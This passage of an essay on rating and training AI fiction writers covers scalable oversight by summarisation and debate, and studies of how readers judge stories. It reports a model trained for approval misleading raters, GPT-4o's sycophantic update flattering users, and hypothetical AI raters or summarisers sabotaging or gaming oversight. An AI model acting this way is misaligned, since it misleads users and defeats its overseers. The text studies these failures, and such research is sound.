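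They also did not repeat the human study, so no raters saw the model's wrong answers, which still made up 28 percent of the total. Training might have made wrong answers more convincing even as it made them rarer. The retest casts doubt on the claim that ordinary RLHF leaves a model no better at the task and more misleading, but it does not show whether people would accept the remaining errors.

The programming result is less affected. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the experiment. The result still depends on ten raters and a reward that checked only two easy tests.

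The human measurement holds up despite the criticism. People who had the passage and were paid to be right approved more wrong answers after the model's training than before. The dispute is about how often developers would train a model under such conditions. For fiction, it may be hard to avoid withholding facts from both the reward model and the policy. A reward model that scores a story's historical accuracy usually has no sources to check it against, and the policy may lack the facts too, so an invented detail stated confidently can score as high as a true one.

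### An update that told users what they wanted to hear

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in products. They attribute those cases to feedback from users rather than from the paid raters normally used in RLHF. Users have no instructions to follow and no right answer to find, so they may give a thumbs-up because an answer is correct or because it agrees with them.

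OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and, a few days later, the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

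According to the second post, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably increased the sycophancy further, because they can favour agreeable answers. It also said that the assistant's memory of earlier conversations could strengthen the effect in some cases. The posts give no figures that separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

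These users could read everything they were judging, unlike the raters in the story experiment, but they could not see how the advice would turn out. Someone who wants to quit a job may welcome an encouraging answer and rate it long before finding out whether quitting was wise. In its first post, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of the assistant changes over time.

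The update passed OpenAI's release tests. It scored well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small share of users who received it in trials seemed to like it. None of these tests measured sycophancy, and the user trials were unlikely to reveal it because they relied on the same kind of approval that had helped shape the model.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out a model by talking to it before release, had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company weighed these impressions against good test scores and satisfied users, and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

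Wen and colleagues warned that developers who check a few outputs by hand may be misled just as their raters were. At OpenAI, the people checking by hand did notice something, but they had no number to weigh against the favourable ones. They were also judging the model's general manner over many conversations, whereas a user who presses the button is reacting to a single reply.

To limit the damage, OpenAI first changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, then restored the previous version of the model. It said that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users volunteer to try new versions early. Behaviour problems such as unreliability or deception could now block a release on the evidence of a tester's impression, even when the measured results looked good. The company also said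 that it would revise its training methods to steer the model away from sycophancy, but it did not promise to stop using thumbs-up ratings, which it still considered useful.

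## Judging a book the rater has not read

In Wen and colleagues' study, raters who had three minutes to check an answer against a long passage often got it wrong. A novel can easily be twenty times as long. Training takes thousands of ratings, so nobody can pay people to read a whole novel for each one. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise work that people cannot assess unaided or cannot afford to assess in full. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as letting a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers have tried two such methods on fiction. Decomposition cuts the work into parts short enough to judge. In debate, two models argue about the whole work in front of the rater.

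### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole books, most of them novels. The model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A fixed program therefore cut each book into passages, the model summarised every passage, and then it summarised groups of its own summaries until only one was left. For an average book, the steps looked like this:

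| Step | What the model reads | How often | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A passage of about 600 tokens | About 200 times | 128 tokens |
| 2 | 10 to 13 summaries from step 1 | About 20 times | 192 tokens |
| 3 | Up to 8 summaries from step 2 | A few times | 384 tokens |
| 4 | The summaries from step 3 | Once | 384 tokens |

On these figures, about 120,000 tokens of a book shrink to at most 384, or roughly 300 to 1. The program also showed the model as many of the preceding summaries as would fit, so that it had some context for later passages.

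A rater compares each summary only with the text that the model read to write it. At step 1 that text is a page or two of the novel, and at later steps it is a few pages of the model's own summaries. Wu and colleagues estimate that a rater takes two and a half minutes to read a passage and a minute and a half to make each comparison. Their raters needed over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, which is more than 50 times as long as one of these small tasks. In the time needed for 100,000 small tasks, raters could have summarised at most 2,000 books.

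The training follows the procedure of Stiennon and colleagues. The model first learns to imitate summaries that raters wrote and then goes through RLHF on the raters' comparisons of its own summaries. The researchers repeated this training several times, using their best model so far to write the lower-level summaries that the higher steps need.

Training began with passages from the openings of books, because the later steps are not useful until the first summaries are passable. Each summary received its own reward, so a good final summary did not raise the rewards for the passage summaries it was based on.

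Wu and colleagues also addressed the preference for long summaries, which had been a problem in the earlier project. They asked raters how well a summary used its length, and found that length then made little difference to the ratings.

### Ratings from people who had read the book

For the final test, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two raters read each book, and each wrote a summary. They then scored the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80 percent of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

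In OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15 percent scored 5. Human summaries averaged about 6, and the model's average was well below that.

The scores for whole books were also lower than the scores for any of the smaller tasks. A mistake in a passage summary carries over into the summaries built on it. A rater at step 3 cannot notice the mistake, because the step 3 summary may be faithful to the mistaken text it summarizes. Decomposition thus saves time partly by having raters judge summaries without reading the original text. Wu and colleagues would have liked raters to look up the original when the summaries were confusing or contradictory, but decided against it because the model could not read enough text at once to do the same, and because it would have complicated the work.

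Training on all four steps worked no better than training on the first two, and the last model trained on all four was noticeably worse than the one before. The researchers could not explain the drop. One possible reason they give for the general difficulty is that comparisons were less reliable at the higher steps, since raters agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent.

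The model's most common fault was confusing characters. It attributed actions to the wrong person and sometimes gave the protagonist the name of a minor character, or even of the author. It often missed the main point, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Many summaries read like lists of events, gave too much space to the early chapters and muddled flashbacks. Summaries of fiction tended to be rated lower. Only six of the 40 books were nonfiction, but all six were among the eleven with the highest average ratings.

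The model also filled gaps from memory. When the researchers renamed many of the characters in a Harry Potter book, the model still replaced "you-know-who" with Voldemort in its summary. Summaries of famous books can therefore make the method look better than it is, which is one reason to test it on new books.

### Clues and slow developments

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The model was given only that passage and reported a marriage proposal, but the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance. Showing the model more of the chapter would probably prevent this mistake.

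A clue in a detective novel is a harder case. It is supposed to look unimportant when it first appears, and the instructions told raters to penalise summaries that included small details. A rater who approves a summary without the clue has followed the instructions, and the clue is gone by step 2. Wu and colleagues give another example, in which love or resentment builds up through small signs scattered across a book. Each sign is too slight for a chapter summary, so the summaries may all omit a prominent theme of the book.

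They trained a model to summarise novels, but the same losses would affect raters who scored a machine-written novel from its summaries. These raters would give no credit for a carefully planted clue, and they would not mark the novel down for a contradiction between the second chapter and the thirtieth if the summaries had dropped either half of it. Prose style would disappear at step 1. Training on such scores would favour novels whose chapters summarise well.

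Summarising the book with a question in mind partly solves this problem. Wu and colleagues added a question to every step so that the model would keep whatever was relevant to the answer. In a small sample of 100 questions, the final text contained the correct answer to 29, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. But the model has to summarise the whole book again for each question, and the rater has to know what to ask. A rater who doesn't suspect that the butler's alibi changes between chapters won't ask about it, and the summary may leave the contradiction out.

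### Two people argue about a story

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to find such things without knowing what to look for. Two equally capable models defend different answers before a less capable judge, and each gains by exposing the other's false claims. Honesty is the best strategy if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this with people instead of models. They used hard questions from the QuALITY dataset, each with two possible answers. Wen and colleagues later used the dataset in the same form. The stories were science fiction and averaged about 6,300 tokens. Two debaters had access to the story, but the judge did not. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. Most of the 19 participants belonged to New York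 University's debating team, and six were on the research team.

The judge gave a probability for each answer and could end the debate or ask for another round. The score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who puts 80 percent on the right answer after two extra rounds scores −0.42. Saying 50 percent at once scores −1, and being 95 percent sure of the wrong answer scores −4.3. The formula rewards judges for stating their real confidence and makes them economise on time.

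The baseline was *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. The researchers regard it as a worst case of RLHF, where one system does whatever wins approval. They also repeated both debate and consultancy with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, debate similar questions. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and they used a second prompt to pick the one most likely to persuade. The judges were language models and 21 people who had passed the training. They also added a baseline in which the judge saw only the question and the two answers. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

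| Study | Who argued | Who judged | Question only | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The language-model judge still did better when it had the story's text, reaching 92.5 percent. Michael and colleagues estimate that their human judges could reach at most about the same score.

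The advantage of human debate over human advisers is only just significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers added the adviser condition late in the study, when some of the participants had changed. But the judges' recorded mistakes explain the advantage. In 52 percent of the wrong verdicts with an adviser, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from the adviser, who was hiding it. In a debate, the opponent has a strong reason to present that evidence. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. GPT-4 was so bad at defending wrong answers that judges did better when it defended the wrong answer (87 percent correct) than when it defended the right one (74 percent). The second row of the table therefore probably reflects the weakness of a 2023 model more than a weakness of debate.

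Accuracy also makes the judges look better than their scores do. Under the scoring formula, they averaged −0.89 for human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 for the other three arrangements. In those three, a judge who had said 50 percent at the start and stopped there would have scored better, because the formula heavily penalizes confident mistakes and also penalizes extra rounds.

The most useful result for training is that when Khan and colleagues selected harder for persuasive arguments, judges became less accurate with a single adviser but more accurate with a debate. The single-adviser result agrees with what Wen and colleagues found when they trained one model for approval. The debate result suggests that the same pressure can help if it acts on two opponents, since the debater with the right answer gained more from it. But Khan and colleagues only selected among finished arguments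 and did not train the debaters on the judges' verdicts. Such training might produce tricks that picking the best of 16 arguments does not.

### Quotations that a program can check

In both studies a program checked each quotation against the story and marked those that matched, so the judge knew which words were really there. Khan and colleagues also ran debates without quotations, using a language model as judge. Accuracy fell because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was highest when the debaters could only quote the story. The debaters' own arguments therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one, and the researchers kept them mainly because people find quotations alone awkward to read.

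Without verified quotations, the side defending the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was correct, and a judge who had never read the real story could not tell the difference. Even when the program marked the quotations it had verified, the language-model judges sometimes believed unmarked ones.

A quotation checker can confirm only that the quoted words occur in the story. Wen and colleagues' model misled its raters with both real and invented sentences, and a checker would have passed the real ones. In a debate, an opponent can answer with the next line of the same scene, but only if the opponent finds it. In the debates that Khan and colleagues examined, verdicts were usually wrong because the honest side chose its quotations poorly. In the human debates, the honest side had missed important evidence in 46 percent of the wrong verdicts. The right line would be harder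 to find in a novel than in a short story, and Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate works with much more evidence.

### When the judge has all the information

A debate may help a judge who has not read the story mostly by giving the judge pieces of it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge lacked. In the other six, which covered mathematics, science, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides. The four judges were all language models, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

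Debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task. The comparison with a judge who answered alone was less favourable:

| Judge | Judge lacks the article | Judge has everything (text questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No gain from debate | Debate did worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate helped | Debate helped (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate helped | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate helped | Debate did worse |

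Debate made no significant difference on the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge. All four judges did best when they read the article themselves.

A quotation from an article the judge has not read provides a new fact, and a program can check the quotation against the article. In a debate about a proof, the judge gets only more reasoning, and a judge who could reliably follow it might not have needed the debate. Kenton and colleagues add that judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for models because developers mostly train them to answer questions directly. They expect some training in judging debates to help.

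They also tested the model arguing for the answer it would have chosen itself, as it normally would in training. With a single adviser, the judge was equally convinced by right and wrong answers, so rewards based on these verdicts would reinforce the model's existing mistakes. With an opponent present, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones. An opponent therefore helps more when the model is wrong more often, and on the questions about articles, where the model chose correctly 88 percent of the time, simply believing the adviser gave higher overall accuracy than judging with an opponent present.

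### Facts about a story and its merit

None of these experiments involved scoring the quality of fiction. The debates were about what happens in a story, and Wu and colleagues' raters scored summaries of existing books.

Some of a novel's merit depends on facts that a debate could bring out. One model can answer the other's criticism that nothing prepares for the ending by quoting three earlier scenes that do. A model can support a claim that the plot comes from another novel by naming that novel, which is the fact that the overseer in Taylor's thought experiment lacked. The program can confirm that a quoted sentence is in the book, but not that it is moving. The rater still has to decide whether three scenes are enough preparation, and somebody who has read only those scenes is badly placed to decide that, because the effect depends on the 300 pages around them.

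It would also be hard to tell whether the method had worked. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that testing an oversight method is difficult because people struggle to evaluate the tasks that need one. The debate experiments avoided this problem by using questions that readers with unlimited time had already answered. For merit, the closest equivalent to those answers would be scores from people who had read the whole novel, like the readers who tested the book summaries, but such readers may honestly disagree.

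### Help for the rater, and whether to trust it

A model can also help raters without arguing a case. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer questions while chatting with an unreliable model. The people did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had done unaided. But in *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which teams of people and AI systems often did worse than one of them alone.

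Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied fact-checking, not fiction. They collected 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written for users and asked whether each was accurate. Their AI rater searched the web, judged each sentence 50 times and gave the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with that verdict. On its own, the AI rater was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for individual human raters and 80.6 percent for majority votes among them.

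The researchers then sent people only the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62 percent or less. The 92 percent in the table follows from their other figures.

| Who decided | 1,638 sentences, AI confident | 280 sentences, AI unsure | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI throughout | 92% | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| AI, with people for the unsure cases | 92% | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw its evidence | 92% | 84.5% | 91.3% |

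Practice probably explains part of the result in the last row, because those raters worked later and could have taken part in earlier rounds. When the researchers tested raters with and without the evidence at the same time, the evidence raised individual accuracy on the unsure cases only from 69.3 to 73.3 percent.

The assistant's effect on raters depended heavily on what it displayed. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did better than unaided raters when it was right but worse when it was wrong. Raters who saw only search results and quoted passages still did better when it was right (79.3 percent against 71.3), and did not do measurably worse when it was wrong. A short written debate between two versions of the assistant did not help. These raters could search the web themselves, so the result fits the finding of Kenton and colleagues that debate helps less when the judge can read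 the same texts as the debaters. However, the debate was tested only on cases where the assistant was unsure, which made the test a hard one.

In a later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1 to 82.7 percent over the whole set. Showing raters the evidence no longer helped significantly, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence made them worse.

All of these schemes depend to some extent on an assistant that is not working against the rater. Jain and colleagues warn that more capable AI raters might learn to sabotage the rating. Their scheme could also go wrong without sabotage, because people check only the sentences on which the AI is not confident. About 125 of the AI's 1,638 confident verdicts were wrong, and no person would have checked them. That loss is modest in a single round of fact-checking, but a policy in training could learn which kinds of false sentence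 the AI rater confidently accepts and produce more of them. The researchers hope that a policy will find it harder to exploit people and AI together than either alone, but in this scheme only the AI would check most sentences.

The rater needs to trust the assistant less if it shows evidence without a verdict, but the assistant still chooses the evidence. In debate, the rater doesn't need to trust either side, provided that one of them finds the flaw and points it out. Khan and colleagues caution that earlier training had inclined their models to honesty, so the results may not carry over to deceptive ones. In decomposition, the assistant is the model that summarises the chapters. If the same model wrote the novel and training rewarded it for the rater's score, it would gain by leaving the weak scenes out of the summaries, much as Christiano's plagiarist gains by leaving the source out of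 the report. Using a separate model for the summaries would remove that reward, but it could still miss the same flaws.

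## General readers and trained writers give different scores

Even raters who read every word of a story without an assistant's help judge it by personal taste. If groups of readers have different tastes, a reward model trained on one group's scores will favour stories that another group would mark down. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing with 516 college-educated people without that training, recruited online.

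### Imitations of fifty authors

The trained writers first wrote passages of up to 450 words, each imitating one of 50 award-winning authors. Their instructions contained 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and a summary of a passage the author had written. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The researchers paired each of the 150 human passages with one by a model, and readers from both groups chose the better-written passage without knowing who had written which. In separate comparisons, readers also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation. The trained writers never judged their own work.

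For 30 of the authors, the researchers then fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model on each author's books. Each model learned to turn a summary of a scene into the author's own text, so it learned by imitation rather than from readers' scores. The table gives the estimated probability that a reader chose the model's passage over the human one.

| Who judged, and what | Gemini, instructions only | Claude, instructions only | GPT-4o, instructions only | GPT-4o, fine-tuned |
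|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 19.3% | 43.3% | 19.3% | 57.8% |
| General readers, quality | 50.3% | 59.7% | 62.1% | 69.9% |
| Trained writers, style | 16.7% | 38.0% | 32.0% | 74.1% |
| General readers, style | 45.5% | 54.1% | 52.5% | 80.3% |

The rise from 19.3 to 57.8 percent among trained writers applies only to GPT-4o, and Claude was already at 43.3 percent without fine-tuning. The two GPT-4o figures come from different sets of passages, covering 50 authors before fine-tuning and 30 after. The researchers also had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward wording and logical slips in the fine-tuned passages, but they describe no clean-up of the human passages.

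The model's final lead among trained writers is modest, with a margin of error from 52 to 64 percent. The paper's odds ratio of 1.87 makes the lead look larger. That ratio divides the odds of choosing the model's passage by the odds of choosing the human one. When there are only two options, this squares the ordinary odds, which are about 1.37 to 1.

Readers' judgments of style and quality sometimes differed. They thought the fine-tuned model's imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro was closer to the original 94 percent of the time, but better written only 49 percent of the time. For Tony Tulathimutte, the figures were 18 and 55 percent. Each percentage is based on 72 judgments, only nine of them by trained writers.

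### How the choice of raters changes the reward

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of the scores a reward model would learn from these choices. A model that learned only from the trained writers would score GPT-4o's passages, written from instructions alone, about 1.4 points below the human ones on average, while one that learned only from the general readers would score them about 0.5 points above. Training a policy on the first model's scores would push it away from this kind of writing, and training on the second's would push it towards it.

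Pooling the two groups' ratings gives a result that matches neither group's preferences. In this part of the study, three trained writers and 19 general readers rated each pair. If a developer pooled all 22, GPT-4o's passages would win about 56 percent of the choices, even though the trained writers rejected them four times in five. The trained writers would have to supply more than 28 percent of the ratings to reverse that result. Casper and colleagues' criticism that RLHF favours the majority applies here, where the majority is whichever group the developer happened to recruit more of.

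Cost is not a decisive reason to avoid trained writers, at least for short passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid them $75 for ten judgments of quality. At that rate, the 5,000 choices that Ziegler and colleagues needed for each style would cost $37,500.

### What the trained writers disliked

Every reader had to explain each choice in two or three sentences. In one comparison between a human imitation of Junot Díaz and one by Gemini, all three trained readers found the human version closer. One complained that Gemini's narrator told readers what to conclude, whereas Díaz would have given a detail and let them infer the rest. Another objected to the overwrought metaphors in Gemini's version. In another comparison, two of the three independently singled out the same awkward image, involving uncooked spaghetti.

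These faults overlap with the features that mark text as machine-written. The researchers ran every passage through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how likely a text is to come from an AI. As the Pangram score rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the chance that a trained writer preferred the passage fell from 69 to 31 percent, while the chance that a general reader preferred it rose from 44 to 56 percent. Clichés accounted for about 16 percent of the link between the score and the trained writers' choices. Leading detection programs flagged 97 percent of the models' passages before fine-tuning and 3 percent after.

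The trained writers may have noticed real faults that the other readers missed. They may also have recognised the style as a machine's, even with the author's name hidden, and scored the passage lower for that reason. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, so it is unclear how much of the gain from fine-tuning came from better writing and how much came from making the text harder to recognise as a machine's.

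The wording of the question may also have mattered. It asked readers to consider how well the ideas flowed together, how natural and smooth the writing was, and how well it achieved its goals. A smooth passage with nothing new in it does well on the first two. Readers might have divided differently if asked which passage they would remember.

### Agreement among experts

Chakrabarty and colleagues also measured how consistently each group judged the same pairs, using Fleiss' kappa:

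kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that readers agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agreed. Kappa was between 0.41 and 0.67 for the trained writers, depending on the comparison, and between 0.08 and 0.26 for the general readers. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, two trained writers would agree on about 70 to 84 percent of pairs, and two general readers on about 54 to 63 percent.

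The trained writers therefore agreed with each other about as much as the raters in well-known RLHF projects, and much more than the reviewers of research ideas in Si and colleagues' study. A reward model could learn the trained writers' preferences from fewer ratings, because those ratings would be less noisy.

The trained writers may have agreed because similar programmes taught them to dislike the same things, so their agreement doesn't prove that they were right. Nor can 28 people represent every kind of literary expertise. Editors of romance or crime fiction might agree with one another just as much and reach different verdicts. Some of the general readers' disagreement may reflect real differences in what they enjoy rather than carelessness, and a single reward for all of them would average those differences away.

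### Six stories and a false byline

Readers' scores also depend on who they think wrote the story. In *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University gave each participant one story and told them, sometimes falsely, that a person or ChatGPT had written it. The final version appeared in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the study had 1,682 participants and used six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes.

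Participants rated the ChatGPT stories as better and more absorbing. They also rated a story higher on both measures if they believed a person had written it. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT stories with a false human byline received the highest ratings.

The experiment has enough participants to measure the appeal of these six stories precisely, but it provides little evidence about other stories. If authorship made no difference, all three ChatGPT stories would still outscore all three human ones one time in 20 by chance. Reducing that chance would require more stories rather than more readers. The byline result is more reliable because the same text can appear with either label. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes several other experiments, with thousands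 of participants, in which readers also gave lower ratings to writing they thought a machine had produced.

In tests without bylines, readers have mostly preferred AI writing, though only by a small margin in the largest test. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, half by AI and half by established authors. His 964 voters preferred the AI stories, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. Neither group of readers was a random sample. In an earlier study, however, AI stories were logical and coherent but less engaging than human ones, co-author Haoran Chu says in The Good Men Project's *People Don't Like Stories They Think AI Wrote*.

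In two further experiments, Sears and Weisberg had 905 people read stories and guess whether a human or an AI wrote each one. Overall, the readers did no better than chance. Those who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better, but saying they knew a lot about literary fiction made no such difference. This does not contradict the results for the trained writers, who had more than a self-reported interest in fiction and were not asked to identify the AI's stories.

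Weisberg suggested that readers liked the ChatGPT stories because they were easier to read and follow, and that they liked the human byline because they wanted authenticity. A preference for easier reading would also fit the general readers' taste for smooth passages. But the experiment varied the author and the byline, not the difficulty of the prose, so it cannot show that ease was the reason. A direct test would compare an easy and a demanding version of the same story, both written by one author.

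Telling raters that a model wrote every story doesn't affect training if they take the same amount off each score, because the reward model learns only from differences between scores. But if raters don't know who wrote each story and mark down those that sound like a machine, the policy gets more reward for sounding human, whether or not its stories improve.

### What people ask a chatbot to write

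In a commercial product, the reader who matters most may be the person who asked for the story. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied over 500,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a collection of logs from people who used ChatGPT for free in return for letting researchers publish what they typed. More than a third of the conversations involved fiction, including role-play, scripts and fan fiction. A few heavy users accounted for much of the fiction.

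Some of these users repeatedly asked for the same story. One made more than 30 similar requests about a news editor called Meredith Lexington, who travels back to 1994 to stop her parents' forced marriage. Between versions, the user made a scarf magical, changed Meredith's school and added a murderer. Such a user may be dissatisfied with every version or enjoy the variations. Gupta and colleagues think enjoyment is often the better explanation, but the logs contain only requests, not ratings, so they can't confirm this.

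*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) uses a larger release of the same logs and a narrower definition of story requests, which make up 10.8 percent of the requests it classified. Of those, 43.5 percent were sexually explicit, compared with 8.5 percent of WildChat as a whole. A model trained on ratings like those of Ziegler and colleagues, which penalised explicit text, would learn to avoid what many of these users wanted. A developer may have good reasons for that, but the ratings would then reflect the developer's policy rather than readers' enjoyment.

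WildChat's users chose a free service that published their conversations, so they may differ from other chatbot users and from people who buy novels. But their requests show that "readers" is too broad a term to decide whose score to use. Someone who wants a thirtieth version of a favourite plot, someone choosing a novel, and a teacher of creative writing could each read the same story carefully and give it a different score.

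### Whether a story that readers enjoy is a good story

One could object that a story is good if readers enjoy it, and that trained writers have a minority taste, which their teachers share. On this view, nobody in these studies has misjudged anything, and a policy that learns to please general readers has learned to write well.

Much of the difference between general readers' and trained writers' scores is legitimate, and the difference alone is not evidence that either group has made a mistake. The working definition of true quality refers to each rater's own informed judgment, so it gives experts no authority over other raters. If a general reader prefers the smoother of two passages, and would still prefer it after rereading both and learning everything relevant about them, the rating was correct for that reader, even if a trained writer disagrees.

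The objection fails when a reader's enjoyment depends on a mistake, as it did in the byline experiment. Readers gave the same text a lower score when they believed ChatGPT had written it, so the top scores for ChatGPT's stories depended on a false belief. Someone defending the objection could call this prejudice that has nothing to do with the story's merit, but they would then have to accept that readers can enjoy a story more or less for reasons unrelated to its quality, which contradicts the objection.

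Originality raises the same problem, as with the copied novel in Taylor's thought experiment. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked the fine-tuned passages for word-for-word copying from the training books and found none in the passages they used. The check was necessary because Liu and colleagues' models had copied long passages after similar training. Chakrabarty's study could not test invention, however, because the people and the models both worked from a plot summary. Readers' impressions of originality are easier to collect, but they cannot establish whether a story is copied. Asano and Bastos studied these impressions in *How Creative is AI writing?* by having 58 people with backgrounds in creative writing rank alternative endings to Japanese stories.

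**Rereading** could raise or lower a reader's opinion of a text. A clue or an odd phrase may make sense only on the second reading, while a striking image may lose its effect. The comparisons by Chakrabarty and colleagues and the ratings by Sears and Weisberg recorded one judgment per reader on each text or pair. Asking the same people again a week later would show whether they still prefer the smoother text.

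These experiments did not test **the structure of a whole book**, because they used passages of at most 450 words, or short stories. One of the trained writers, surprised by the model's humour and irony, pointed out afterwards that the test had used excerpts and not a novel, according to the Brazilian magazine Revista Bula. Wu and colleagues' readers finished entire books but scored only summaries of them.

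**Considered judgment** is the only one of the four that Chakrabarty and colleagues built into the rating itself. They required written reasons and excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. That limit is lenient, since reading two 450-word passages in 30 seconds means reading 1,800 words a minute. Most readers presumably took longer. The working definition calls for comparing a reader's quick verdict with the same reader's slower one, which the researchers did not do.

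The literary scholar Mark McGurl, whom Gupta and colleagues quote, has a different reason for doubting that pleasing the reader is enough. Writing about Amazon's self-publishing service, he warned that treating the reader as a customer who is always right could defeat the purpose of reading fiction. He argued that people read novels partly to encounter an author's independence, and that a story written to satisfy a reader's every wish is closer to a private fantasy. He could be wrong about many readers, perhaps including the user who kept revising Meredith Lexington. If he is right about others, they would sometimes prefer a story they had not asked for. A developer could test this by letting readers finish such a story before they score it.

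## Why scoring stories one at a time makes them alike

In the experiments so far, readers scored single texts or chose among a few. A reader who enjoys a story about a vanished lover cannot tell from it that the same model has written a hundred others about vanished lovers. Spending more time on the story would not help, because the repetition shows only when many of the model's stories are read together.

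Doshi and Hauser measured this effect in stories written by people in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). They asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to each write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group worked alone. A second group could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. In these two groups, 88 percent of the writers asked for at least one idea. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing that some of the writers had been offered help.

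| Compared with writers working alone | One idea available | Five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | 5.4% higher | 8.1% higher |
| Usefulness rating (suits its readers, could become a published book) | 3.7% higher | 9.0% higher |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | 0.87 points higher | 0.72 points higher |

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent the meaning of a text. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the texts have nothing in common. Doshi and Hauser multiplied this value by 100 to get their scores. The increases were about a tenth of the range of the unaided stories' scores, which was 8.1 points.

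The less varied groups thus got higher marks for novelty. This could happen because raters compare a story with what they have read before, which included only a few of the other stories in the experiment. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by asking for an idea but the stories as a whole become less varied. The least creative writers gained most, and the most creative gained little. Every request on a topic used the same wording, so writers who could phrase their own requests might have received more varied ideas.

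### How training magnifies a taste for the familiar

Nobody trained a model on those ratings. Training adds a pressure of its own, because a policy rewarded for one story at a time gains nothing by varying. Without a KL penalty, it would earn the highest average reward by writing its best-scoring story every time. With the penalty, the ideal policy gives each story a probability proportional to

ρ · exp(r / β)

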